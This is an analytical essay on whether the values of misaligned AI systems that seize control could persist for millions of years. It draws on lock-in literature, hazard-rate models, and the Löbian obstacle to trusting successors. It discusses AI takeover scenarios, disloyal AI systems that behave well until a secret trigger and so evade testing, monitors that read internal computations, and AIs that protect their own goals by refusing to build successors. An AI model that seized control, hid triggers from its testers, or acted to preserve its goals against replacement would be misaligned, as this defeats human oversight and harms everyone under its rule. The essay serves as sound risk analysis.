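# Could misaligned AI lock-in be permanent? The arguments that it would erode

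## What it would mean for an AI's values to be permanent

Misaligned AI lock-in is a possible future in which AI systems with goals that people would reject take control of the world, and those goals govern it for a very long time. Many writers on AI risk treat such a takeover as an irreversible loss. Sceptics reply that this control could not last, because the systems' goals would change or lose out to other goals.

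Suppose that AI systems run every army, mine, power station and chip factory on Earth. Their developers trained them to raise industrial output, and they came to value output itself, even when nobody has a use for the goods. People survive on land the AI systems have not needed yet, but no group of people has the weapons or money to change anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) likens the surviving humans to the giant pandas that people now conserve, and classes a world like this as an existential catastrophe. The term covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dispute is over whether the loss in this world would be permanent.

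Permanent lock-in means that the AI systems' values would last, even as much else changed. The systems in the example would replace their hardware, redesign their factories and probably leave Earth.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers, or people generally, would reject. Its values are the things it ultimately tries to bring about, not the steps it takes along the way. Writers on the subject mostly use "values" and "goals" interchangeably. Value drift is a change in an agent's or a civilisation's goals that the earlier goals would not endorse. If AI systems that want to produce as many goods as possible switch from steel to aluminium because it lets them make more, their values have not changed. If they come to care about how beautiful the goods are and let output fall as a result, their values have drifted. The definition mentions endorsement because some goals include instructions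 for their own revision. An AI that wanted whatever its makers would want after long reflection could change its mind about nearly everything without value drift.

The AI systems that seize power are very unlikely to be the ones that hold it ten thousand years later. For their values to last, those values must survive every handover to a successor, meaning an AI system that an earlier one builds, trains or turns itself into. The original systems don't have to survive. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes the same distinction for human rulers: whether their values persist matters much more than whether a given individual or regime does.

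The last consideration is what kind of power holds the values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A singleton may contain billions of separate agents, but it is no longer a singleton if an independent space colony or an alien civilisation lies within reach. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

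Values could also stop changing with no singleton in charge. The economist Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that people conflate two processes. In one, a power with stable values takes over and forbids deviation. In the other, competition in a stable universe slowly makes the fittest values common. Only the takeover would preserve what the AI systems in the example happened to want. Competition might well produce values that never change again, but those values may not include a love of output for its own sake.

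### Two definitions of lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. (The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.) A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any serious chance afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

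Finnveden and colleagues base the uncertainty in this definition on the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give, one who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course but still had to treat things like the weather as chance. A less informed person can therefore say, without contradiction, that an AI regime has a 50% chance of being the kind that almost certainly lasts.

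The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, had already described existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. Finnveden and colleagues quote his book's definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". The two ideas are the same for an asteroid strike that kills everybody, but they differ for rulers who could change course and never would, because the bad future would then persist even though changing it was possible.

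In the factory world, the humans can change almost nothing about the future. The AI systems can change whatever they like, including their own goals, since they own the hardware those goals run on. They leave their goals alone because they care about output, and an AI that stopped caring about output would produce less of it. If lock-in requires that nobody is *able* to alter the outcome, this world is not locked in, which seems like the wrong answer. Forethought counts worlds run by people who could change their views but won't among the central cases the concept ought to capture. The definition by Finnveden and colleagues considers only what is likely to happen, not what anyone is able to do. Under that definition the factory world is locked in, because the AI systems will probably keep producing goods.

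They concede that their definition puts a society that rashly fixes its first guess about how to live in the same class as a thoughtful one that is open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments. The definition also has no precise threshold, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

Value drift ends a value lock-in only if it moves those in power outside the reduced set of values, so the strength of the sceptic's case depends partly on how broadly that set is defined. If the set contains only the exact goal the AI systems held when they took over, almost any drift would end the lock-in. But if it contains every goal that people would reject, the AI systems could drift for a billion years without leaving it, for example by valuing output, then beauty, then prime numbers.

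### How long is permanent?

Hardly anyone argues that an order could be permanent in the literal sense that nothing could ever end it. Finnveden and colleagues list what could stop even a perfectly loyal and well-defended AI regime: a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable energy that the second law of thermodynamics predicts, or a universe-wide disruption. Hanson expects competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here".

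A more modest claim is that the order lasts until usable resources run out, which would be roughly when the last stars burn out. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* puts that date at about a hundred trillion years from now. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, since a regime that cared only about stability could give up growth and new technology.

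Arguments about AI takeover mostly rely on a still weaker claim, that the order lasts long enough to settle most of what matters. Finnveden and colleagues count something as a value lock-in if it holds for at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is, even if aliens break it up later. Forethought requires the effects to last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole life. A regime could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If civilisation lasts a hundred trillion years, ten million is a tiny fraction of its life. But at a tenth of the speed of light, which the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* assumes for space settlement, ships from Earth would reach the far edge of the Milky Way in about 1.3 million years. A regime that lasted ten million years could by then have decided who owns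 every star in the galaxy and what each is used for.

### What a sceptic has to deny

People who argue about lock-in often conflate three separate claims: that it is feasible, that it is likely, and that it lasts.

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible. They say that, given AGI, the world's main powers could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for millions and plausibly trillions of years, *if they wanted to*. Forethought goes further and argues that lasting effects of some kind are reasonably likely to begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. It expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. Finnveden and colleagues also give a general argument that civilisations tend to end up in some kind of stable state. If every year brings some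 fixed chance of entering such a state, a civilisation that lasts long enough will eventually enter one.

The claim that lock-in lasts means that if misaligned AI systems take over, their values stay in charge. A sceptic has to deny this conditional but can stay neutral on much else, including how likely a takeover is. Giving a takeover one chance in a million, for example, implies nothing about how long the result would endure. Showing that lasting lock-in is infeasible would be enough, but it isn't necessary, and it would require showing that no design could work, however careful its builders were. It is easier to argue that the AI systems that actually took over would not have a design that makes lock-in last, or would get it too late.

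This gap between what is feasible and what would happen is wider for misaligned AI than for a human dictator with obedient machines. The feasibility argument depends on someone having learned to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. In a misaligned takeover, the human developers have failed to do this, and the AI systems would have to do it with their own successors, though they might be much better at it than people were.

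How much the sceptic must prove also depends on what "permanent" means. If it means that nothing could ever end the lock-in, the sceptic has to prove very little. If it means lasting until the stars burn out, the sceptic need only show that something would end the regime at some point in a hundred trillion years. If it means lasting long enough to settle most of what matters, the sceptic must show that erosion would come early and would not just lead to another set of goals that people would reject.

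### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a state which has lasted so far ends. Tarsney uses a constant rate *r* to model how long any deliberate change to the world persists, so the chance that the changed state still exists after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

For an even chance of lasting a billion years, set this equal to one half. Then *rt* = ln 2, or about 0.693, and *r* = ln 2 / 10<sup>9</sup>, which is about 7 in 10 billion a year. The same sum works for any length of time:

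| Even chance of lasting | Constant hazard needed, per year |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 7 in 1,000 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion |
| 100 trillion years | 7 in 1 quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) |

A locked-in state that faces any constant risk of ending, however small, will eventually end. For an empire with an even chance of lasting a century to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its annual risk of ending would have to fall by a factor of ten million, to about 7 in 10 billion. Even at that rate, its chance of lasting ten billion years would be about one in a thousand, and its chance of lasting until the stars burn out, in roughly 100 trillion years, would be one half raised to the power of 100,000.

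The sceptic's argument here depends entirely on the rate being constant. Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly to keep the model simple and partly to make assumptions unfavourable to the view he is testing, that effects on the far future mainly determine what people ought to do now. He grants that the risks might fall over time, but notes that growing technological power has repeatedly introduced new ones.

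If the hazard falls over time, a government's chance of lasting is much higher. Forethought describes a government that can first secure itself for ten years, uses those ten years to secure the next twenty, then uses the twenty to secure forty, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage carries a 1% chance of failure. The government then has about a 76% chance of surviving 27 stages, or about 1.3 billion years. If the risk stayed at 1% per decade instead, its chance of lasting even ten thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. If the chance of failure also halves from each stage to the next, the risks across all stages add up to about 2%. Leaving aside aliens and the second law of thermodynamics, the government then has roughly a 98% chance of never falling.

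Uncertainty about the hazard also helps the case for permanence. Someone might be 80% sure that an AI regime would face a hazard of one in a million a year, and give the other 20% to a hazard of one in a trillion. The regime would almost certainly last a billion years at the lower hazard, but would have virtually no chance of doing so at the higher one. So even though this person thinks the regime would probably crumble, they should give it about a 20% chance of lasting a billion years. A sceptic would need to be very confident that the hazard stays high to make that chance negligible.

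The dispute is over whether AI rulers could lower the hazard, how far, and how soon. Sceptics offer four reasons to think it would stay too high. First, AI systems would fail to pass their goals on intact to their successors, and the drift would add up over generations. Second, competition would spread whichever goals help their holders grow and win, whatever the first rulers had wanted. Third, copying mistakes and hardware faults would accumulate until the stored values no longer matched the original. Fourth, a goal that never changes would eventually run into problems that nobody foresaw when it was set.

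## The case that AI-held values could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues base their case for lasting lock-in on three claims about a world with AGI. First, people could record a complicated set of values and keep the record intact far into the future. Second, they could set up an institution staffed by AI systems that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped it or the values required it to stop. Third, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed this institution, it could defend itself for at least millions of years.

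The authors think their arguments about storage and defence are solid. They are less certain that the institution would keep pursuing its values. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have found every way an AI system's goals might drift.

They are more confident about millions of years on Earth than about longer periods. Lasting billions of years would be harder, because complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years. The institution would have to move into space by then, where it might meet aliens. Over trillions of years, physics could also bring surprises, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries. Even so, leaving aliens aside, they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that a trillion-year society is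 possible, and their own estimate is above 50%.

A text doesn't record how its writers would have judged cases they never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI mind could be a much richer record, because later generations could question it. Before being stored, it could spend a long time with an institution's founders, learning how they would apply their goal to many unusual cases. Enough redundant copies would then protect it from random faults.

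### How an institution could keep its goal when its members drift

Perfect storage does not prevent value drift. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a mind can change its goals while running correctly, simply by learning something. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate component, new facts might never affect them. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and experience changes all of these. If AI systems are similar, any that runs for long enough might drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe an institution that could keep its goal even if some of its members lost theirs.

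Suppose an institution exists to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, one of the goals they mention. Forty thousand years after its founding, a mining company asks permission to build engines that can move asteroids. The engines would supply a lot of metal, but someone could use them to drop an asteroid on a city. The founders never considered such engines, so the institution has to work out how the ban applies to them.

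The institution could begin by booting up a copy of its AI judge saved at the institution's founding. This copy has never served as judge, so its values have had no chance to drift. It only has to learn what the case requires, such as what the engines do and how the world has changed. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

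The judge would have forty thousand years to catch up on, though, and whoever briefs it could sway the verdict. The institution could guard against this by booting up many copies and briefing each one differently. For example, one might hear about the metal first and another about the ruined city. The copies could also criticise each other's briefings before discussing the case together. If their verdicts depended on the order they heard the arguments in, they would themselves regard that as a sign that something irrelevant had influenced them.

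The copies could then take a majority vote, which removes drift that is effectively random. If each copy has a 1% chance of going astray, a majority of three copies would go astray in about 3 cases out of 10,000, and a majority of five in about 1 out of 100,000. But this only works if the copies go astray independently. If one clever argument would corrupt any copy, a thousand copies that heard it would all vote the wrong way. Copies of a single mind are especially likely to share such a weakness.

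A freshly booted judge can't do all the institution's work. The engineers who inspect asteroid engines, for example, need long experience, which might cause their goals to drift. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise them and approve every new design. These supervisors wouldn't have to follow every detail, because their main job would be to stop anything catastrophic. They might also have tools for reading the engineers' internal computations. A supervisor could then detect that an engineer's goals had changed without being exposed to the argument that changed them.

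Supervisors could also raise false alarms, because it is easy to summarise a good decision in a way that sounds terrible to someone who lacks the background. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either strict rules about what counts as a faithful summary, or a very high bar before a less-informed copy may conclude that a better-informed one has gone wrong.

For jobs that need little memory, the institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. The systems would have less time to drift, and the tests would only need to cover short periods of experience. Tests could still miss a disloyal AI system that behaved well until it saw a signal that it could recognise but its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To guard against this, the institution would have to supervise any system that met an unprecedented input, or find the hidden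 plan by reading the system's computations.

The last resort is to refuse to think about the problem. If an argument about asteroid engines kept dividing the judges, the institution could ban the engines and accept the loss of metal. It could also build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everyone else away from it. An institution more afraid of drift could stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values. In the extreme case, it could also stop technological progress, so that no judge ever faced a new kind of case. Even an incoherent goal could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

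However, an institution that halted technological progress too early might never be able to leave Earth. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone who reflects for long enough might end up acting in much the same way, whatever values they start with. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in any values they liked.

With all these safeguards, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. The safeguards look strongest against drift that affects a few systems at random, and weaker against a flaw in the original judge, since every copy would inherit it. Refusing dangerous inquiries could help with that, but only if the institution noticed the danger while some of its judges were still loyal.

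### Defending the institution

An institution whose values never changed could still lose a war. The argument about defence concerns what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and tries to keep its position.

Past governments depended on people who could stop cooperating. A dominant institution would have loyal AI systems to run its power stations and command its army, so a strike by everyone else would not seriously harm it. Its opponents would have to attack it, and it could watch them closely enough to catch most attempts early. It would mainly need to stop them from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

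In the most extreme version, one loyal AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing speed of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone on Earth would have cost roughly $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make the world far richer. They also doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage when power is very centralised.

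Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have an even chance of surviving them for about 700,000 years. An AI regime would therefore have to be sturdier than humanity to last for millions of years, but it probably would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mostly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled, and they don't catch biological diseases.

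### The argument from historical change

The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop his subjects from worshipping any god but Aten. He had other gods' names erased and, as Finnveden and colleagues recount, gave his own monuments names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, Egyptians slowly returned to their old religion and tore down much of what he had built.

A sceptic can point to a long list of rulers who wanted their order to last forever. Some had enormous power, but every society has kept changing anyway, for very different reasons. A ruler who avoided invasion might die of old age, and a dynasty that solved the problem of succession might fall to a new technology. So even if AI removed several causes of change, past experience suggests that others would emerge.

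In a 2025 Forethought essay, the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles into a slot. This shows that a long period of change doesn't have to continue forever. But the ball settles because friction slows it, and the comparison doesn't establish whether anything in history works like friction. Answering that requires examining why past orders ended and whether those causes would still operate.

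In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian governments were short-lived for inherent or accidental reasons. If the causes were accidental, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

A government that ruled the whole world would face neither invasion nor foreign influence, both of which have changed past societies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted about twelve years before its enemies destroyed it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but it began to rearm, without being invaded, after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues note that a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether there will be one.

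Competition between societies is probably the hardest source of instability to remove. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thinks that advanced technology would reduce most sources of instability but wouldn't necessarily end this one. He suggests that competition might end if the first group to develop AI that automates research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead over everyone else within months, if rival powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He doesn't claim that any of these will happen, and he says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

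**Ageing and succession.** Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long totalitarian governments last. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a summary of the argument by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of Khrushchev, who made the Soviet Union less totalitarian after Stalin died. Caplan says that to keep up with richer rivals, totalitarian states have to expose their future leaders to the outside world, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system. He concludes that the greatest dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government.

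In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan argues that later rulers tend to be milder because revolutions bring true believers to power, while a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber the believers. An AI regime wouldn't have to recruit from whoever wanted the job, because it could fill every post with a copy of an AI system it already trusted.

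It isn't clear how much difference death makes, though. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a database of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power, then modelled a world in which rulers don't age. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that the most authoritarian leaders would rule about four years longer on average than the twelve or so they rule now. Few dictators die peacefully, and most lose power to the dangerous people around them. Caplan, by contrast, thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal.

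The average may be the wrong number to look at. A participant in a discussion of *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried about the rare dictator who would keep firm control for more than a thousand years. If 2% of dictators managed this, they would raise the average reign by at least twenty years, five times Sandberg's estimate. But every ruler in the database was mortal, so we can't learn much from it about how common such dictators would be.

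*When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, also casts doubt on the importance of death. It finds that most changes of leader create opportunities for regime change, but that a dictator's death in office does not. The system he built usually survives him. This doesn't refute Caplan, because what matters for lock-in is a regime's aims, and these can change while the regime survives. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for decades after Stalin's death but killed far fewer of its own people.

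The evidence suggests that living forever wouldn't be enough to keep a ruler in power. Having subordinates who never want to replace the ruler would matter more. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would all have to want the same outcome, but an ambitious man's copies might each want to be in charge.

New technology can spread new values by making them useful or by changing how people communicate. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation had invented all the major technologies. Forethought adds that change should slow well before then, as fewer possible inventions remain.

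Nobody knows when a civilisation would reach technological maturity, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might be able to lock in its values before then. When several groups are about equally strong, a new invention can help whichever group has values that suit it. It is much less likely to help a powerless group overthrow one that already controls nearly everything. Technology could still bring a regime's goals into conflict. Suppose a regime wanted to stay in power, obey its human population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If some invention led people to want a different government, the regime would have to give up at least one of these aims.

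**Rebellion.** Some coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, this kind of coup would be impossible. Other rebellions succeed even though the government's supporters fight back, but a regime with a large enough lead in weapons and numbers could defeat them. Forethought thinks there might not be any rebels at all, because most future minds will probably be AI systems, and whoever designs them could make them endorse the government.

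Each of these causes could plausibly disappear, so the historical record is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. But this argument depends on a single power having no serious rivals and on its subordinates staying loyal forever, and no past ruler has had either advantage. If either condition fails, much of the historical evidence applies again.

Hanson doubts the loyalty condition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of a book by MacAskill that contains an earlier version of the argument, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Individuals' values also change during their lives. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing what it does, and old programs tend to stop working properly as everything around them changes.

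Cities and nations change partly because their members die and new people replace them, which wouldn't happen in an institution made of copied AI systems. But a single person's values also change between the ages of 20 and 60, and a person is a closer comparison to an AI system that keeps learning. In the software example, people can store an old program perfectly, but they often have to alter it to keep it working.

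Finnveden and colleagues try to get around this by keeping a stored judge unchanged while other systems learn and do the work under supervision. Hanson also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module. The proposed safeguards don't require that, but they do require the supervisors to recognise drift. Hanson's objection therefore applies to the part of the argument that Finnveden and colleagues consider less certain.

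### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all these safeguards on its first day. Forethought calls the process described earlier, in which a government uses each secure period to secure another one twice as long, "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues likewise expect that an institution could increase its stability gradually. This would let it spread out the cost, develop the technology as it went, and even decide later exactly which values to keep.

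How long such a regime lasts depends heavily on the risk of failure in each period. The table assumes that the first period is ten years:

| Chance of failure in each period | Chance of lasting 1 million years (17 periods) | Chance of lasting 1 billion years (27 periods) | Chance of lasting 1 trillion years (37 periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| 10% | 17% | 6% | 2% |

With a 10% risk in each period, the regime would probably fall within the first 1,300 years, so a sceptic who thinks 10% is realistic can say that most such regimes would be temporary. But the regime would still have a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which is high for one that starts out so fragile. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000.

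If each period is twice as long as the one before and the risk per period stays the same, the annual risk roughly halves from one period to the next. If the risk per period also halved each time, even a regime with a 10% risk of failing in the first period would have about an 81% chance of never failing.

There is a little evidence that the risk falls at first. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that new dictators are very likely to lose power quickly because they have many enemies. The danger declines as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because they age. An AI ruler might get the early decline without the later rise. But this pattern covers only a few decades, so it can't establish that a regime could keep reducing its risk for a million years.

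There are two reasons to be cautious about the sums. First, they assume that only the falling risk connects the periods, but a hidden flaw in the original judge could survive every period until some unusual case exposed it. Second, they count calendar years. Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems could think much faster than people, and they quote Hanson's suggestion that a typical emulated human mind might live through a thousand years of experience in a single calendar year. At that speed, a decade would contain ten thousand years of experience, so if drift comes from thinking and learning, securing even the first decade might be very hard.

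### Whether the case applies after an AI takeover

The case depends on people having solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of it would be enough. Human-level AI would be capable enough to run the institution, so nobody would need to align anything much smarter. The AI systems could also be slow and expensive compared with unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. And their values would only have to be similar to their makers'.

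Finnveden and colleagues say they won't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They only argue that if nobody solves alignment, the likely result is misaligned AI systems ruling the world, not a return to life as usual.

Some of their safeguards would probably still work. An AI system doesn't need to understand its own goals to copy itself, so it could save an untouched original and consult it later. The original would be less useful if the system's goals referred to itself. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for copies of human minds, which might conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. An AI system that wanted as much reward as possible for itself could have the same problem with its copies. And if several AI systems with different goals took power together, they would first have to agree on whose original to save.

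## The argument that AI systems would not pass on their goals intact

Misaligned AI systems would exist because somebody tried to give an AI one set of goals and it ended up with another. If those systems took power and wanted their goals to last, they would eventually face the same problem of giving an AI the intended goals when they built successors, and they would have to solve it almost every time. Suppose they adopted a new design once a year, and each design had a one-in-a-million chance of coming out with different goals. The original goals would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. If they adopted a new design every day, that would fall to about 1,900 years.

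Goals could also change even if nothing had gone wrong at the start. Hanson's comparison with software in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* suggests how this could happen. Old programs degrade unless people keep altering them, and each alteration can introduce new faults. An AI system that ran factories for ten thousand years would need many alterations, and any of them could affect its goals.

Software rot can be partly overcome with an emulator, a program that imitates an old machine. People use emulators to play forty-year-old games on modern computers, and an AI regime could keep its original mind running in the same way. It could check the emulator exactly by comparing its output with the old machine's, whereas nobody has an equally exact test of whether a redesigned mind has kept its goals. But the emulated original would be no more capable than before, so to benefit from ten thousand years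 of progress, the regime would have to let newer systems do most of the work.

The people most worried about an AI takeover hold a belief that also gives reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. As Hanson (2025) paraphrases their case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing that training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want outside its training context. If that is right, an AI that trained a successor would know little about what the successor would want in new situations. Anyone who expects both a misaligned takeover and permanent lock-in has to explain why AI systems would be better than people at predicting what a trained mind will want.

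### Separate goals and spread-out goals

How hard it would be for an AI system to pass on its goals intact depends partly on whether it keeps them separate from what it learns. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Older chess programs worked roughly like this. One part scored positions, counting a queen as about nine pawns, and another searched for moves that led to high scores. An engineer could make the search a thousand times faster without changing the queen's value. An AI with this design could pass its formula to a successor unchanged, though the formula's concepts might one day stop fitting the world.

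Today's AI systems are more like people, whose values are spread through their habits and intuitions. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and researchers can't yet pick out the ones that hold a particular goal. Further training, the usual way to make such a system more capable, changes the same numbers and so can also change its goals. So far, these systems support Hanson's doubts about a separate module for values.

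An AI with spread-out goals might be able to build one with separate goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, raises the possibility that an AI produced by today's training methods could work out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that understands itself. That system could then improve itself at much less risk to its goals. But the first AI would have to write those goals down, which means working out what it wanted in every kind of situation that might matter. The new system would preserve any mistake, so the original goals would be at high risk in this one handover instead of at slight risk in each of thousands.

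### Why an AI might not want a smarter successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in May 2023), the legal scholar Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. A more capable successor, he argues, would threaten the AI that built it in the same way that superhuman AI threatens people. The paper disputes the common assumption that any capable AI would improve itself as fast as it could because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

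His example is an AI that developers trained by rewarding it for making paper clips. It creates a more capable successor and gives it a copy of the same reward rule. If the rule rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the successor will probably win. The AI could avoid this by connecting both systems to a single reward signal, so that each is rewarded whenever either makes a clip.

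The shared signal still wouldn't be enough, because of goal misgeneralisation. During training, a system can learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward instead of what the developers meant to reward. Salib describes a system that learned to open locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers moved the system to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

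The first AI may likewise have learned to care about bending metal into a certain shape, because that was how it had always made clips. A successor trained on the shared signal might discover that casting is faster and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI never cared about the clips themselves and would consider the successor a dangerous failure. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among its billions of numbers. People face the same difficulty when they try to read an AI's goals.

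Salib argues that an AI's response to this danger would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor. An AI that could align successors before it could improve itself would go ahead safely, while one that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would go ahead unaware of the risk, at least for a while. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest ability to gain, since most people can follow the argument, and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

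AI systems already help train more capable ones, but they do so because people ask them to, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if they could decide for themselves. The prediction also depends on an AI caring more about keeping its goals than about gaining ability, which might not be true of a system that had never thought about its own goals.

Salib argues that self-improvement is less likely than people think, but his argument also partly supports permanence, because an AI that refuses to build a successor it can't trust doesn't risk having its goals replaced by the successor's. Goals would drift between generations only if AI systems built successors before they could align them. They might do this because they overlooked the danger, because rivals left them no time, or because they wrongly believed, even after careful and unhurried work, that they had solved the problem.

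A mistake of this kind would be hard to reverse. Salib points out that a successor whose goals had drifted would not want to turn back into the original, because it would want to preserve its own goals. Drift would therefore replace one set of goals with another that a capable system would defend. If later systems were also better at alignment, most of the drift would happen early. As an illustration, if the first handover had a 20% chance of changing the goals and that chance halved with each later handover, the original goals would have about a 65% chance of surviving every handover, however many there were.

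### Whether an AI could prove that its successor is safe

The safest way for an AI to trust a successor would be to prove mathematically that it will behave as intended. An agent "tiles" when it builds successors that keep the properties it cares about. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an idealised agent that acts only on proofs could tile, and found a surprising difficulty.

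Imagine an AI that runs furnaces. It takes an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action won't cause an explosion. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't check everything the successor will do in advance, because the successor will think of things that it can't. So it has to rely on a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from these axioms that the action is safe.
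2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The AI can't prove the second step, even though the argument looks obvious. For the false statement that 1 = 2, the AI would have to prove that *if* its axioms prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2. Its axioms already prove that 1 does not equal 2, so it could then conclude that they never prove 1 = 2. That amounts to proving that its axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

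Löb's theorem extends the result to every other statement. If the axioms prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", then they already prove P. The AI can therefore rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved the same thing itself. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on a site for the forum LessWrong, calls this inability to form trust the "Löbian obstacle".

One awkward way around this problem is for the AI to build a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. The AI can trust this successor because it can prove that the weaker axioms are reliable. But that successor can trust only one with still weaker axioms. If the original AI started with a thousand levels of axioms, the line of trusted successors would end after about a thousand generations, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

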